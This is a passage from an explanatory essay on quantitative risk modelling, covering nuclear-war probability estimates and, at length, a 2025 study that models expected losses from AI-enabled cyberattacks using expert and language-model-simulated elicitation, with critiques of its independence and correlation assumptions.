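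Years without such a war are evidence against the high end of the range. Both countries have had long-range nuclear missiles since about 1960. The chance of getting through 65 years without a war would be about 4% at a rate of 5% a year, compared with 98% at 0.03% a year. The record makes the high rates less plausible but does little to distinguish among the low ones. The years are also not fully exchangeable, since warning systems and relations between the two countries have changed.

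In 2018, Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville published a broader model, which includes 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start and a collection of 60 historical incidents. The 2013 figure covers only part of the danger because it leaves out deliberate attacks, which the 2018 model includes.

### AI-enabled cyberattacks

Companies already use simulations to estimate cyber risk in dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a leading framework, FAIR, that breaks the risk into factors and uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the expected loss. There is less evidence about how AI changes those factors. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must therefore depend heavily on expert judgement, which the NRC has also used for reactors.

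The most detailed attempt so far comes from researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and several other organisations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

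The probability of success is itself the product of probabilities for up to 14 steps, drawn from a standard catalogue of what attackers try to achieve. Murray and colleagues asked experts for the probability of each step given only that the previous step succeeded. They justify this by saying that an attack fails if any step fails, but that isn't quite enough to make the method valid. Suppose the first and third of three steps both succeed when one fair coin lands heads, and the second succeeds when a separate fair coin lands heads. All three succeed a quarter of the time, but their method would give an eighth. The method works if an attacker can reach each step only after succeeding at all the earlier ones, which is reasonable to assume for many attacks, but not all.

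Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. An AI system's scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, are at the top. Experts estimated each factor for an attacker whose AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A user can then raise the score and see how the expected loss changes. The method assumes that good performance on these tests carries over to real attacks, including steps the tests don't measure, such as deceiving people.

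Murray and colleagues modelled probabilities with a beta distribution and the other factors with a PERT distribution, a version of the beta defined by a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. They asked experts for the most likely value because experts find it easier to give than a mean, and the simulation accounted for the difference between the two. For example, a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100 give a mean of 23.5.

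The hard maximum keeps out impossible values but may also exclude disasters that could happen. Murray and colleagues think the damage from an attack probably has a very long upper tail, and that modelling the tail separately would be better than expecting experts to allow for it.

#### Human experts and simulated ones

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Each expert needed to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts.

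They compared the two groups on the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If two of the three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the expected loss would be 11 times too low. The two groups' predicted total increases differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases, so good agreement on the probabilities gave little assurance about the total.

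The language model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt said this AI could solve all the easier ones too. The human answers had problems as well. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. The experts who disagreed most with the group did not reliably give wider ranges.

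#### Results and correlation

In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. In all nine, the expected loss was higher with an AI that could solve every task in the two tests than with the October 2025 AI. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. AI has also advanced a great deal since October 2025, so that setting no longer describes the best systems.

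In the two scenarios where AI lowered the expected loss, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the language model's stated rationale was that AI tools of the time might get in skilled attackers' way. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without AI, which lowered the means. For example, if a factor's range narrows from 1–100 to 5–20 while its most likely value rises from 10 to 12, its mean falls from 23.5 to 12.2. Part of the apparent benefit of AI therefore probably comes from how the language model expressed its uncertainty.

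Murray and colleagues divided the change in the logarithm of the loss among the four factors. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers, tripled the chance of success and left the other two factors unchanged, those changes would account for 39% and 61% of the increase in the logarithm. The factor that contributed most differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty about the total, and that uncertainty mostly grew as the assumed AI became more capable.

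For each draw, the computer picks one expert and takes every factor from that person's distributions. This keeps each expert's answers together, which Froolow's synthetic estimates did not. The shared test scores also link the factors. But the network has no other common source of uncertainty, so if an expert is unsure about something that affects several factors, those factors still vary separately.

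The available data also suggest a negative correlation between the number of attempted attacks and their success rate. Attackers publish little about their failures, so analysts know more about successful attacks than about attempts. Suppose they know that there are 100 successes a year, but not whether these come from 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate or 10,000 with a 1% rate. If the two cases are equally likely, ignoring the correlation and drawing each factor independently would give a mean of about 300 successes, three times the known number.

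The models also leave out how defenders would respond, and they treat attackers as having full use of the AI's abilities, with no working safeguards. Both choices tend to raise the estimates, though the models also leave out wholly new kinds of attack, which tends to lower them.

The distribution of results describes uncertainty about the *expected* annual loss, so its 95th percentile is not the loss in the worst year out of 20. A very bad year could be much worse than the average because attacks can spread between connected systems and one flaw may expose thousands of companies at once. An insurer faces the same risk when all the houses it covers are on the same coast.

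### Data, correlation and checking

| Model | Main evidence | What connects the factors or losses | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Failure records for parts, expert judgement | Shared failure rates, common causes | Failure rates and weak points; the overall accident rate only roughly |
| Hurricanes | Storm records and insurance claims | One storm damages many buildings | Damage after each storm, but not the rarest losses |
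| Nuclear war | False alarms, near misses and judgement | A crisis affects alarms and decisions | Whether the highest rates are plausible |
| AI misuse | Incomplete incident reports, human and simulated experts | One expert's outlook, AI ability | Some losses and attack rates, but not what would have happened without AI |

Hurricane modellers have the best opportunities to learn from mistakes, because a storm can test their damage estimates within months. Reactor analysts have good records of how pumps and valves perform, but very few severe accidents to study. The nuclear war model has a long record of peace to draw on, but that record is hard to interpret because so much depends on a decision that nobody has yet made. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so the AI models could in time have more data than the reactor or nuclear war models, but analysts will still have to work out how much of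 any rise in losses is due to AI.

Checking each factor separately is not enough if nobody checks the links between them. WASH-1400 had data on single control rods, but it was wrong by a factor of hundreds when it combined them. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when asked on *Nuclear Reactors*, an edition of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, whether the study's findings might be right without there being any way to measure it.

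Modellers can still make parts of their work testable by publishing predictions for the intermediate steps. For the AI models, these could include how many groups will attempt a given kind of attack in the next year, how often they will succeed, and whether both numbers will rise together. The estimates for the AI of October 2025 are a year old, so researchers could start by comparing them with what attackers have done since.
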